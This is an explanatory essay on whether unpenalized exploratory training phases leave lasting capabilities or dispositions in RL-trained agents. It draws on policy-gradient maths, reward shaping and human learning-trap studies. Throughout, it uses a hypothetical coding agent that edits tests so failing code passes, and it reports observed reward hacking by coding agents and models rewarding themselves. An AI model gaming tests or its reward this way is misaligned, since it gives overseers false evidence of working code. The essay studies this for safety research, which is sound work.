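# Do Unpenalized Exploratory Training Phases Leave Lasting Capabilities or Dispositions?

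## What an unpenalized phase is and what counts as persistence

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers use it on robots and on large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. An unpenalized exploratory phase is a period of training in which the system tries different behaviours and loses no points for any of them.

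There are practical reasons to want such a phase. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe agents that act on prior knowledge before looking around an unfamiliar environment, and they train agents to explore first. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) suggest that some machine abilities may need a childhood-like period of play before work. The worry is that behaviour left uncorrected during the phase will reappear when performance counts. The phase could leave behind knowledge, skill, habit or nothing, depending largely on what exactly it left out. Researchers also use the same few terms for quite different arrangements.

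### Training by reward and penalty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international group of researchers, describes how developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio and becomes a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples such as expert demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. All of these stages change the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes.

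The policy is the rule, stored in the weights, that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model's actions are pieces of text or commands to a computer. A robot's actions are movements of its motors, and its situation is whatever its sensors report. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A reward is a number that makes the behaviour in a rollout more likely, and a penalty is one that makes it less likely.

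Designers often give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, but in practice this usually still penalizes failure. In Ye and colleagues' method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the update depends on each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the three failures less likely even though none received a negative reward.

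Suppose a coding agent, a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands, works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer from which it should not be able to reach anything else. It receives a program with a bug and tests that fail because of the bug. When it stops, a script runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The agent can get this reward by fixing the program or by editing the tests until the broken program passes them.

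Real training environments look much like this. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that their builders take a reported bug and its fix from a public code repository, restore the code to an earlier state, and reward the agent for passing the tests that the fix made pass. The tests are only a proxy for a correct repair, and training reinforces whatever passes them. Reward hacking is earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, and Gui lists modifying or deleting tests among the known ways to do it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering" and includes skipping tests and altering expected outputs. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a set of programming problems in which agents can edit the test files or hard-code the answers, and observed explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

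An exploratory phase could come at several points in this sequence. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places it before reinforcement learning. The agent tries its own actions at points along an expert's demonstration, and in one version of the method it learns to predict their results, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking site. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places the phase at the start of reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues alternate, with one training step for exploring and the next for doing tasks. They also let the finished agent explore a new environment for a fixed number of steps, write a summary of what it found, and work from that summary. This later exploration changes no weights, so it leaves behind only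 text. For a robot, the natural place would be early practice in a simulator, where falls cause no damage.

### Four meanings of "unpenalized"

In the simplest case there is no training signal, so the agent acts and no update follows. The coding agent could delete every test in the sandbox and its policy would be the same afterwards. Anything that lasts has to be outside the weights, as it was for the agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island with text files as their only lasting memory. The method of Zhang and colleagues uses no rewards, but it does have a training signal, because the network learns to predict the next screen. The same network chooses the next action, so learning to predict can change how the agent acts.

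A phase can also reinforce every behaviour equally. Xiong and colleagues have a model write a group of answers to each question, then give every answer an advantage of 1 without checking it. They call this unrewarded exploration, after the classic experiments in which rats wandered through a maze without food and ran it well once food appeared. The name is a little misleading, because the rats got nothing for any path, whereas the model is pushed towards every answer it produces. Under this scheme, training would reinforce both the coding agent's repairs and its test edits.

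Other phases use only an intrinsic reward, one computed from the agent's own experience, such as how new or surprising a result was to it. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to text, with an incentive for novel and diverse behaviour. Ye and colleagues use an exploration reward that is close to intrinsic. They set the agent no task, list the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer ought to find, and reward the fraction found, so finding six out of ten gives a reward of 0.6. The reward is not purely intrinsic because people drew up the list. With a pure novelty reward, the coding agent's first edit to a test file would be rewarded but its fiftieth would get almost nothing, so the habit would be reinforced less. Rollouts that find little new still score below the group average, though, and become less likely.

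Finally, designers can keep the task reward and remove every penalty. Passing the tests earns 1, and nothing is subtracted for deleted files, broken features or altered tests. This is the riskiest arrangement for the coding agent, because editing the tests earns the full reward whenever it works. Training still makes failed attempts less likely, because it compares each attempt's reward with the average. To avoid that, a designer would have to discard the failures and train only on the successes.

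Whether a phase is monitored is separate from whether it is penalized. An environment where nobody inspects what the model does can still have many rewards and penalties. The coding agent's sandbox is an ordinary example; as Gui notes, this kind of training scales because it needs no human judgment. On the island, by contrast, nothing was scored but every run was fully recorded. It is easy to confuse the two when reading safety research. If a model picks up a habit of editing tests in an unmonitored sandbox, the obvious explanation is that editing the tests was rewarded, and the missing penalty may have mattered much less.

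### Capability and disposition

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and take no position on whether models are agents in any deeper sense. They illustrate the idea with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In poor light Kevin gets some of them wrong, but he still has the ability. If he had merely memorised the labels of the particular vases he was shown, a perfect score would be no evidence that he could detect forgeries.

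A disposition is what a system tends to do when several courses are open to it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and point out that, unlike a capability, a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. One of their test questions offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model that takes the first option and a reckless one that takes the last both choose badly, even if they can calculate the averages. The researchers predicted models' behaviour better by measuring capabilities and propensities together than by measuring either alone. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice also expects developers to consider propensities,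 such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities when they search for sources of risk.

Suppose the coding agent spends an exploratory phase investigating its sandbox. It learns where the test files are, which ones the scoring script reads, and that the script doesn't check whether they have been changed. Afterwards, a developer gives it ordinary repair jobs, and it repairs the programs. When the developer explicitly asks it to make the tests pass by editing them, it succeeds on the first attempt, while an agent that hadn't gone through the phase would have to search for the right files. The phase has left a capability without the disposition to use it unprompted. Detecting this requires two measurements, one in which the agent is explicitly asked to edit the tests and one in which it can either edit them or repair the program, with no hint about which to do.

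The opposite result may well be more common. Current coding models can already edit a text file, so a phase can teach them little about how to do it, but it can change how often they do it unasked. A capability is also much harder to rule out than a disposition. If an agent never edits the tests after the phase, that is some evidence about its tendencies but almost none about what it could do on request.

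### Can a training phase be play?

Trying things out with little at stake has been studied longest in animals and children, where it is called play. *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* (Burghardt, 2010) gives five criteria for recognising play in any species, and a behaviour must meet each of them in at least one respect.

1. The behaviour does not fully serve a purpose in the setting where it occurs. A phase without a task meets this easily. A phase with a task reward mostly does not, because there the behaviour is what earns the score.
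2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake. One item is enough, so an agent that picks its own activities could qualify before anybody settles whether it enjoys them. Burghardt leaves pleasure out of the short version of the definition, since it is hard to establish in a turtle or a fish.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing: unfinished, exaggerated, clumsy, too early or out of order. A coding agent that starts patches and drops them would pass. One that works in the sandbox exactly as it works on a customer's code would fail.
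4. The animal repeats it in a similar but not rigid form. Training supplies plenty of repetition, so the open question is variety, and a policy that has narrowed to a single routine does not meet the criterion.
5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free from strong stress or competing urges. A model has no hunger and no predators. A phase with no score at stake is the nearest equivalent, and it is only an analogy.

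None of the criteria in this list concerns punishment. A young animal at play can still fall or get bitten, so play is unpenalized only in a loose sense, and findings about it apply imperfectly to training. Burghardt (2011), in *Defining and Recognizing Play*, describes a range from seemingly atavistic behaviour to play that is valuable or even essential for development, and says that only empirical research can determine where a given case falls. A training phase could therefore meet every criterion and have no lasting effect.

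### Three tests of persistence

By the mildest test, an effect of a phase persists if it is still measurable after the phase has ended and other training has followed. For example, a developer could end the exploratory phase, train the coding agent on something unrelated, such as mathematics, and then count how often it edits tests. To tell whether the phase affected that count, the developer would need to compare it with the count for the same model given the same amount of training without the phase. Zhang and colleagues made roughly this kind of comparison for capability. After reinforcement learning, agents that had started with the early experience performed substantially better than agents that had started with imitation alone. The reinforcement learning rewarded success at the tasks the phase was meant to prepare agents for, so the result is evidence of a lasting head start, but it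 does not show whether an effect would survive later training that works against it.

A different test, transfer, is whether the effect appears in a new setting. Kevin's memorised vases show why this matters. An agent that improves only in the sandbox it has explored may have learned little beyond that sandbox. For a disposition, the developer would check whether the agent edits tests in a customer's repository, and then try a less similar task, such as seeing whether it alters the checking formula in a spreadsheet when the totals don't match. An effect can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other, since a habit might last for years in the setting where it formed and never appear anywhere else.

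The most demanding test is whether the effect survives training that pushes against it. The developer penalizes test-editing and trains until the agent stops. If its rate of editing falls to the twin's and stays there, in other settings too, the disposition is gone for practical purposes, though the capability probably is not. If the rate drops in the sandbox but stays high elsewhere, or rises again within a few updates after the penalty ends, some of the effect survived the correction. Effects stored in an agent's notes need separate treatment because training the weights does not change the notes. A habit recorded there can outlast a good deal of correction, but deleting the file may be enough to end it.

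## What a training update changes when nothing is penalized

A training phase can have a lasting effect only if it changes something. When the effect is in the weights, a short calculation shows what changed and by how much. The calculation is crude because it assumes the agent has only two behaviours, but it distinguishes removing the penalties from removing the training signal, which sound alike.

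### The policy-gradient rule

Give each action a number, called its logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(ℓ(a)) / Σ exp(ℓ(b))

Here ℓ(a) is the logit of action a, π(a) is its probability, and the sum runs over every available action b. Actions with higher logits are more likely. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

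Policy-gradient training moves each logit in the direction that raises the expected reward. A small increase in ℓ(a) raises π(a) at a rate of π(a)(1 − π(a)), and it takes probability from every other action b at a rate of π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the rule:

expected change in ℓ(a) = step size × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the average reward for action a and r̄ is the average over everything the policy does.

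Suppose the coding agent tries to repair the program 90% of the time and edits the tests the other 10%. Half of its repairs pass the tests, and all of its edits do. With a step size of 1, the rule gives these changes:

| Scoring | Average reward | Change in the edit's logit | Change in the repair's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for passing, no penalty | 0.55 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) = +0.045 | 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.55) = −0.045 |
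| 1 for passing, minus 1 for editing the tests | 0.45 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.45) = −0.045 | 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.45) = +0.045 |
| No reward for anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, one step raises the probability of an edit from 10% to about 10.8%. This increase is small, but training repeats the step many times, and the push grows as the edit becomes more common, reaching 0.105 at a probability of 30%.

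The edit becomes more common because it earns 1 while a repair earns 0.5 on average, not because it goes unpenalized. A penalty of 0.2 would only slow the increase, a penalty of 0.5 would stop it, and anything larger would make the edit less common. If every repair succeeded, a repair would earn as much as the edit, and the edit would not become more common even with no penalty.

The rule also makes penalties relative to the other scores. Subtracting 1 from every score, so that success earns 0 and failure earns −1, leaves the updates unchanged. If every attempt in a phase scored −1, the scores would produce no update.

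When nothing is rewarded, the update rule does not change the policy. Any learning then has to come from another signal, such as the next-screen prediction that Zhang and colleagues used.

A real language model assigns logits to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than to whole behaviours such as "edit the tests". These logits all depend on the same weights, so an update on one task can also shift behaviour on others. The rule gives the direction in which training pushes a behaviour in the setting where training happens, but not how far the change spreads.

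### Comparing attempts within a group

Nobody can compute the average score over everything a policy might do, so trainers use the average score of a group of attempts at the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. For four attempts scoring 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

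If all the attempts in a group score the same, there is nothing to compare, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) sets every advantage in the group to zero. In the coding example, about 13% of groups of four would be all successes or all failures, and they would contribute nothing to the update. The same thing happens once the agent edits the tests on every attempt. Every attempt then scores 1, so the task reward neither strengthens the habit nor undoes it.

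### Giving every answer the same advantage

In GRPO, equal rewards normally give every response an advantage of 0. Xiong and colleagues set it to 1 in their "unrewarded" phase, reasoning that without rewards every response should count equally. They keep the rest of the GRPO objective. The objective raises the probability of each token in a sampled response relative to the policy that produced it, and caps how much a single update can gain from doing so. It also divides each response's contribution by the response's length and subtracts a KL term, which measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy.

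Reinforcing everything sounds as if it should have a large effect, but probabilities must add up to 1, and on average the pushes cancel. In the simplified model, an advantage of 1 for every attempt changes an action's logit by

step size × (the action's share of the group − its probability)

and its expected share is its probability. For example, take groups of four attempts. About 66% of the time no attempt edits the tests, and the edit's logit falls by 0.1. About 29% of the time one attempt does, and the logit rises by 0.15. Groups with two or more edits produce larger rises, and the average over all groups is exactly zero. Any single run can still wander, because each step has some luck in it.

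If the reference is the starting model, the KL term has no effect on the first step because the two models are identical. On later steps it pulls the model back towards the reference. This pull was weak in the mathematics runs, where the coefficient was 0.001.

Dividing by length still pushes the agent towards shorter answers when every advantage equals 1, because it is equivalent to giving each answer a reward of 1 divided by its length. If editing the tests took 100 tokens and a repair took 400, the "unrewarded" phase would push the agent towards editing about as strongly as the ordinary task reward would under the same division by length. These lengths are invented, but shortcuts are often shorter than honest work, so a designer who wanted a neutral phase would have to check for this effect.

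Xiong and colleagues support the phase with a theorem that the updated policy is, on average, at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the model producing the samples already favours better tokens at least as strongly as the reference model does. Specifically, at every point in an answer, the ratio of the sampling model's probability for a token to the reference model's must never fall as the token's true usefulness rises.

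The theorem's result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If it holds, the sampling model is already at least as good as the reference before the update, and the update only preserves part of its advantage. When the two models are still identical, the ratio is 1 for every token and the paper's formula returns the original policy unchanged. If the sampling model leaned towards worse tokens, the same algebra would guarantee a decline. So the theorem describes how training can preserve an improvement, but it doesn't explain where the improvement comes from.

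The models did get better at mathematics and at operating screens during the phase, so the actual runs differed in some way from the idealised first step. One possible cause is the length term, which would help a weak model that often ran past the 3,072-token limit before it reached an answer.

### Bonuses for novelty and progress

An intrinsic reward enters the rule in the same way as a task reward, so all else equal, a reward of a given size produces the same update whether the behaviour earned it by being new or by working. Suppose the phase has no task reward, but editing a test file earns a novelty bonus of 0.5 because the agent has rarely done it. If the average reward is 0.05, the edit's logit rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.045, the same increase as with the unpenalized task reward.

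A permanent bonus can change which policy is best. With a penalty of 1 on editing, the average reward is 0 for an edit and 0.5 for a repair, but a lasting bonus of 0.6 for edits would put editing ahead again. Designers more often let the bonus fade, for instance by dividing it by the square root of the number of times the agent has done the thing, so that 0.5 becomes 0.05 by the hundredth time. The best policy is then eventually the same as it would be under the task reward alone. However, the logits stay where the bonus left them until another reward moves them, and if the task reward is the same for two behaviours, nothing restores the original balance between them.

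One kind of bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, and they used a simulated bicycle as an example of what can happen with other bonuses. Its trainers rewarded the learning program for progress towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in small circles and collect the progress reward on each lap.

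Their remedy starts from a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take γ = 1. Riding from a potential of 3 to a potential of 5 earns 2, and riding back costs 2, so a circle earns nothing. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel and only the potentials at the beginning and the end are left. With the usual convention that the final state has a potential of 0, every path from the same starting point gets the same total bonus, and the ranking of policies can't change.

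Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this holds in any Markov decision process, a task in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. They also proved that any bonus that depends on the states and the action but lacks this form makes the wrong policy best in at least one task.

The neutral form includes a penalty, because undoing progress must subtract as many points as making it added. A phase that gives points for progress and never takes any back is not guaranteed to be neutral. Ye and colleagues' exploration reward, which gives points for the fraction of places and objects found, lacks this guarantee, as one would expect of a reward meant to teach exploring. Most novelty bonuses also lack it, because how new something is depends on the agent's whole history and not just on its present state.

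The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, and a run that stops early may produce a different one. When training compares only the total scores of attempts from the same starting point, as in the coding example, an undiscounted bonus of this form adds the same amount to every attempt and so has no effect. Such a bonus is useful only in methods that assign credit to individual steps.

### Traits that the reward does not mention

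A reward usually concerns one thing, such as whether the tests pass. Plenty of other features of the agent's behaviour can shift along with it. Soubki and colleagues derive a formula for this and find that it is the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, the formula is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

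where s measures how much of the trait an output has, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability more than outputs without it.

Suppose the coding agent leaves out explanatory comments in all of its test edits and in 20% of its repairs, whether or not they succeed, so 28% of its attempts have no comments. One unpenalized step raises the share of edits from 10% to 10.8%. The share of attempts without comments then rises to about 28.7%, even though nobody rewarded the agent for leaving them out.

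To test the covariance formula on a language model, the researchers gave a small one, with half a billion parameters, multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with an answer that "another person" had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the condition. After 100 updates, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs where suggestions were right 50% of the time, two of three at 75%, and two of three at 90%. The effect was near zero when suggestions were right 25% of the time or less. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so following suggestions that are right half the time is rewarded twice as often as guessing. The formula matched the measured changes to within 0.016.

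The formula accounts for a change between two checkpoints once both exist, but as Soubki and colleagues note, it doesn't forecast the rest of a run. It also needs a fixed definition of the trait, which is harder to give for a pattern inside the network than for something visible in the text. One remedy they suggest is to subtract points for the unwanted trait, which isn't an option in a phase without penalties.

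Rewards for correct answers usually don't depend on how a model words its reasoning, either. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that training on such rewards permits unbounded drift into strange or seemingly nonsensical language, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose when the model had to learn reasoning that nobody could elicit from the base model. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, so preserving a trait that the reward doesn't target may still reduce it.

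### Where the policy starts

Training can change the proportions of two behaviours even when their rewards are equal. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns, shows why with a toy model. Both behaviours have the same advantage, but the update rule multiplies that advantage by each behaviour's probability, so the logit of the more common one rises more. Suppose one way of repairing a program has probability 0.6, another has 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 is failure. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the logits of the two methods rise by 0.06 and 0.03, and the first method goes from twice as common as the second to slightly more than twice as common. Geodesic proves that this ratio keeps growing throughout training, assuming a softmax policy, a single task, exact updates and at least one inferior action.

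This is perhaps the most plausible way for a brief exploratory phase to have lasting consequences. The phase might only raise the probability of editing the tests from 10% to 30%, but the next round of training with an unpenalized task reward would then reinforce that behaviour more than twice as strongly. A penalty also acts in proportion to how often the behaviour occurs, so it has a stronger effect on a common habit than on one the agent shows once in a thousand attempts.

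The starting point matters less when the rewards differ. In another version of the toy model, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds. If the two start out equally likely, the policy moves to the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the policy learns honest work first but moves to the hack with enough further training. When Geodesic replaced the exact updates with small samples, some runs that had looked safe picked up the hack early because the policy happened to sample it in the first few steps.

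Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. Suppose one way of thinking leads the model to do a task to be helpful, and another leads it to do the task for the reward. If both produce the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward, and the more common one becomes even more common. The training curves are identical whichever motive is more common, and the difference appears only in new situations where the two lead to different behaviour. Geodesic says its toy models do not prove that the same effects will appear in large language models.

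Some evidence comes from language models. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The later training amplified behaviours from pretraining, and the models settled on one dominant style of output. Similarly, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that the success rate of each reasoning pattern stayed fairly stable during reinforcement learning, while the frequency of the patterns changed. In those runs, training changed what the model tended to do more than how well it could do it. Koller's drift on new kinds of reasoning suggests that this is less true when the task requires something the base model can't already produce.

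Chance can also determine which behaviours training reinforces. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a two-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, mostly questions about the model itself, yet all ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, at least one produced hyphenated word salad, and another gave itself full marks within its answers. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and a model this small is probably easier to destabilize than a large one. Still, no outside standard favoured one personality over another, and small differences in sampling seem to have been enough to make the runs diverge.

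### Varied training and general strategies

Exploratory phases tend to be varied, and variety may affect which traits come to dominate. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training produces a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. A reward-seeking coding agent would begin each job by working out what the scoring script checks. Training could instead produce a collection of local skills, such as knowing how to fix a particular kind of error.

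In the toy model, every attempt uses either reward-seeking or a skill local to the environment. Each approach has a success rate in each environment, which improves with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts more successful and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts level and improves much faster. Adding environments helps whichever approach carries over better between them. Working out how a task is scored might carry over widely, unlike a trick for one type of bug. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

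This depends on many assumptions, several of which the post calls unrealistic. It assumes that both approaches can eventually reach perfect scores, that getting better at one doesn't help with the other, that gains from different environments add up, and that extra reasoning has no downside. The main result also requires that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill, so it would not follow if reasoning about the scoring script usually wasted time.

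Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal treatment. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework against several reinforcement learning set-ups. Such measurements could test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. However, they depend on reliably identifying which attempts show the trait, which is harder for a motive than for an action such as editing a file.

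The hypothesis about varied training applies to an exploratory phase only if the phase rewards something. If an agent gets a point for passing the tests in each of hundreds of different sandboxes, it has hundreds of occasions on which working out the scoring earns reward, but it has none if the sandboxes are unscored.

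## How penalties cut exploration short

The main argument for lifting penalties starts from the fact that a trial-and-error learner usually finds out what an action leads to only by taking it. If an action goes badly once, the learner may avoid it and so never discover that the bad result was unlucky or had some other cause. Jerker Denrell and James March, who study organisations, called this the hot stove effect. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, illustrate it with a weekly lecture series. Someone who finds the first lecture dull may stay away and go on believing that the whole series is dull, while someone who finds it unusually good will come back, hear some ordinary ones and correct the mistake. Overly unfavourable beliefs therefore tend to last longer than overly favourable ones, which tend to be corrected by further experience.

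Policy-gradient training has the same problem, because it multiplies every update by the action's probability. Suppose early penalties push the coding agent's probability of opening the test files from 10% down to 0.1%. If opening them later becomes useful, the logit will recover about a hundred times more slowly than it would have from 10%, and most groups of attempts will contain no example of the agent opening them to learn from.

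### Learning traps

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience. In their experiments, people played beekeepers who saw one cartoon bee at a time and chose whether to harvest honey from its hive. The bees differed in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body, and two of these determined which bees were dangerous. People gained 1 point for harvesting from a friendly bee and lost 3 for harvesting from a dangerous one. If they avoided a bee, they lost no points but didn't learn whether it was dangerous.

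Suppose the dangerous bees are the ones that have both spots and six legs. A participant harvests from one, loses 3 points and concludes that spots mean danger. The participant then ignores legs and avoids every spotted bee, including the friendly two-legged ones. Every bee the participant approaches from then on is friendly, so all the new evidence fits the false rule. In a round of 16 different bees, this rule earns 8 points. The correct rule would earn 12, but nothing on the screen shows the participant that 4 more points were available.

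*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than a quarter of participants learned the correct rule when they got no feedback on the bees they avoided. Most settled on a single feature. Another group also saw what each avoided bee would have done, and most of them learned the correct rule. Both groups faced the same penalty, so the penalty created the trap only in combination with the missing feedback. FORRT's replication database lists two successful replications of the basic result in its entry *The limits of learning*. In one of them, the difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

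Rich and Gureckis's 2015 simulation of the task helps explain the trap. One simulated learner got feedback only on the bees it approached, and it fell into the trap. Another got the same amount of feedback, but on randomly chosen bees, and did not. The trap therefore depends on which evidence is missing rather than how much. It also disappeared when the simulated learner could not narrow its attention to one feature, although that learner took longer to learn to avoid the dangerous bees.

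In an accompanying experiment with 101 people, those who got feedback only on the bees they approached explored more at the start than those who got full feedback, perhaps because they understood that approaching was the only way to learn. They still ended up less accurate, choosing correctly on 71.5% of test trials, compared with 81.5% for those who got full feedback. On average, they also thought that 36% of the bees were dangerous, when the true figure was 25%.

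It's hard to get people out of the trap. Hayes, Young and colleagues report in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that giving each bee unique markings, adding chance to the outcomes and hiding some of the features didn't help in the 2018 study, and that some of these changes made learning worse in general. Hayes and colleagues had more success when they let trapped participants watch the choices of another player who used the correct rule. Nearly 40% of them then found the rule, even though they never saw what the other player earned. Most did not, and Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) also found in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* that most participants stayed trapped, mainly because they had difficulty working out the other player's rule from the choices alone.

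### The size and timing of losses

Li and colleagues found that more frequent losses made people less likely to fall into the trap. They reversed the payoffs, so that three quarters of the bees lost people 1 point and the rest earned them 3. Among people who got feedback only on the bees they approached, this made the odds of using the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule about eight times higher in the final test. If losses simply discouraged exploration, making them more frequent should have had the opposite effect.

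Li and colleagues suggest that losses make people pay closer attention, but there may be a simpler explanation. Under the reversed payoffs, someone who follows a one-feature rule approaches eight bees in a round and loses a point on four of them. The mistake is now approaching too many bees, which produces visible errors, whereas under the original payoffs it was avoiding too many, which produced none. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a penalty can correct a false belief if the learner keeps incurring the penalty.

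Liu, Newell and colleagues tested timing by changing the order of the first 24 bees (*Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, 2025). In the example with spots and six legs, spotted bees with two legs and plain bees with six legs are friendly but have one suspicious feature each. One group of participants could meet only one of these two kinds before the first dangerous bee, a second group could meet both, and a third saw the bees in a shuffled order.

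| Order of the early bees | One-feature rule at the end | Correct rule at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One kind of ambiguous friendly bee before the first danger | 42.7% | 40% |
| Shuffled | 21.3% | 48% |
| Both kinds before the first danger | 28.9% | 54% |

These figures are for people who got feedback only on the bees they approached. With full feedback, no more than 8% ended up with a one-feature rule in any order.

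The last order in the table is the closest these experiments come to an unpenalized phase, and it did not reliably lead more people to the correct rule than shuffling did. In a repeat with more abstract pictures, fewer people fell into the trap, but again no more of them found the correct rule. The penalty-free stretch lasted only six bees, though, and a longer one might work better. Participants could also choose to avoid some of those six, and a phase without penalties can't correct a belief unless the learner meets the cases that would contradict it.

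### What children learn by paying the cost

Young children seem to escape the trap more often than adults, even with the penalty in place. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) replaced the bees with 16 wooden blocks, each black or white and either spotted or striped. Blocks with one of the four combinations of color and pattern, such as white stripes, were bad. The rest were "zaffs", which made a machine show a happy face. Players started with four stickers or stars, gained one for each zaff they put on the machine and lost two for each bad block. They got no feedback on blocks they put aside.

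The clearest comparison involved 64 children aged four to seven and 45 adults. Four- and five-year-olds tried 89% of the zaffs, six- and seven-year-olds 77% and adults 70%. A player following a one-feature rule would try 67%. On the first four turns, the researchers also asked the players to guess what each block was, and they found no evidence that children and adults guessed differently. But when the youngest children expected to lose stickers by putting a block on the machine, they still did it about 76% of the time, compared with 29% for the older children and 6% for adults. Nearly all of the children had correctly answered a question about the penalty for a bad block, so a failure to understand the penalty doesn't explain the difference.

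Exploration helped the children find the correct rule. Among players who ended up with either kind of rule, the odds of having the correct one were about ten times higher for four- and five-year-olds than for adults, and more than three times higher for six- and seven-year-olds. After the researchers accounted for how many blocks each player had tried, age made no detectable difference.

Another experiment supports the view that evidence rather than age was responsible. Liquin and Gopnik chose the blocks for the players, so that some saw all four combinations, as a typical young child would, and others saw only three, as a typical adult would. Among players who saw all four, 59% of children and 43% of adults learned the correct rule, compared with 16% of children and 6% of adults among those who saw three.

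Gaining this knowledge left the youngest children with fewer rewards than the adults. They finished with an average of 8.75 stickers, little more than the 8 they would have had by trying every block, while the adults averaged 11.16 stars. A one-feature rule used perfectly from the start would have given 12, and the correct rule 16. The children might have made up the difference in a longer game, since the correct rule gives 4 more per round than the one-feature rule, but only if they had used what they knew. In the further experiment, where the researchers taught the players a rule and then let them choose freely, four- and five-year-olds avoided only 43% of the bad blocks, compared with 93% for adults.

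So the children stayed willing to explore after they had the answer, perhaps because of poor self-control or because they still wanted to see what would happen. Their knowledge was also fairly narrow. When the blocks were blue instead of yellow, the difference between children and adults was no longer statistically significant. Because the study compares people of different ages, it can't show how a period of free exploration would affect a given learner.

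### Narrowing without a penalty

Instruction can have a similar effect. In a 2011 study, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. An adult deliberately showed some of the children one function, a tube that squeaked when pulled. With the others, the adult either appeared to discover the squeak by accident or demonstrated nothing. The children who were taught played for less time, tried fewer things and discovered fewer of the other functions.

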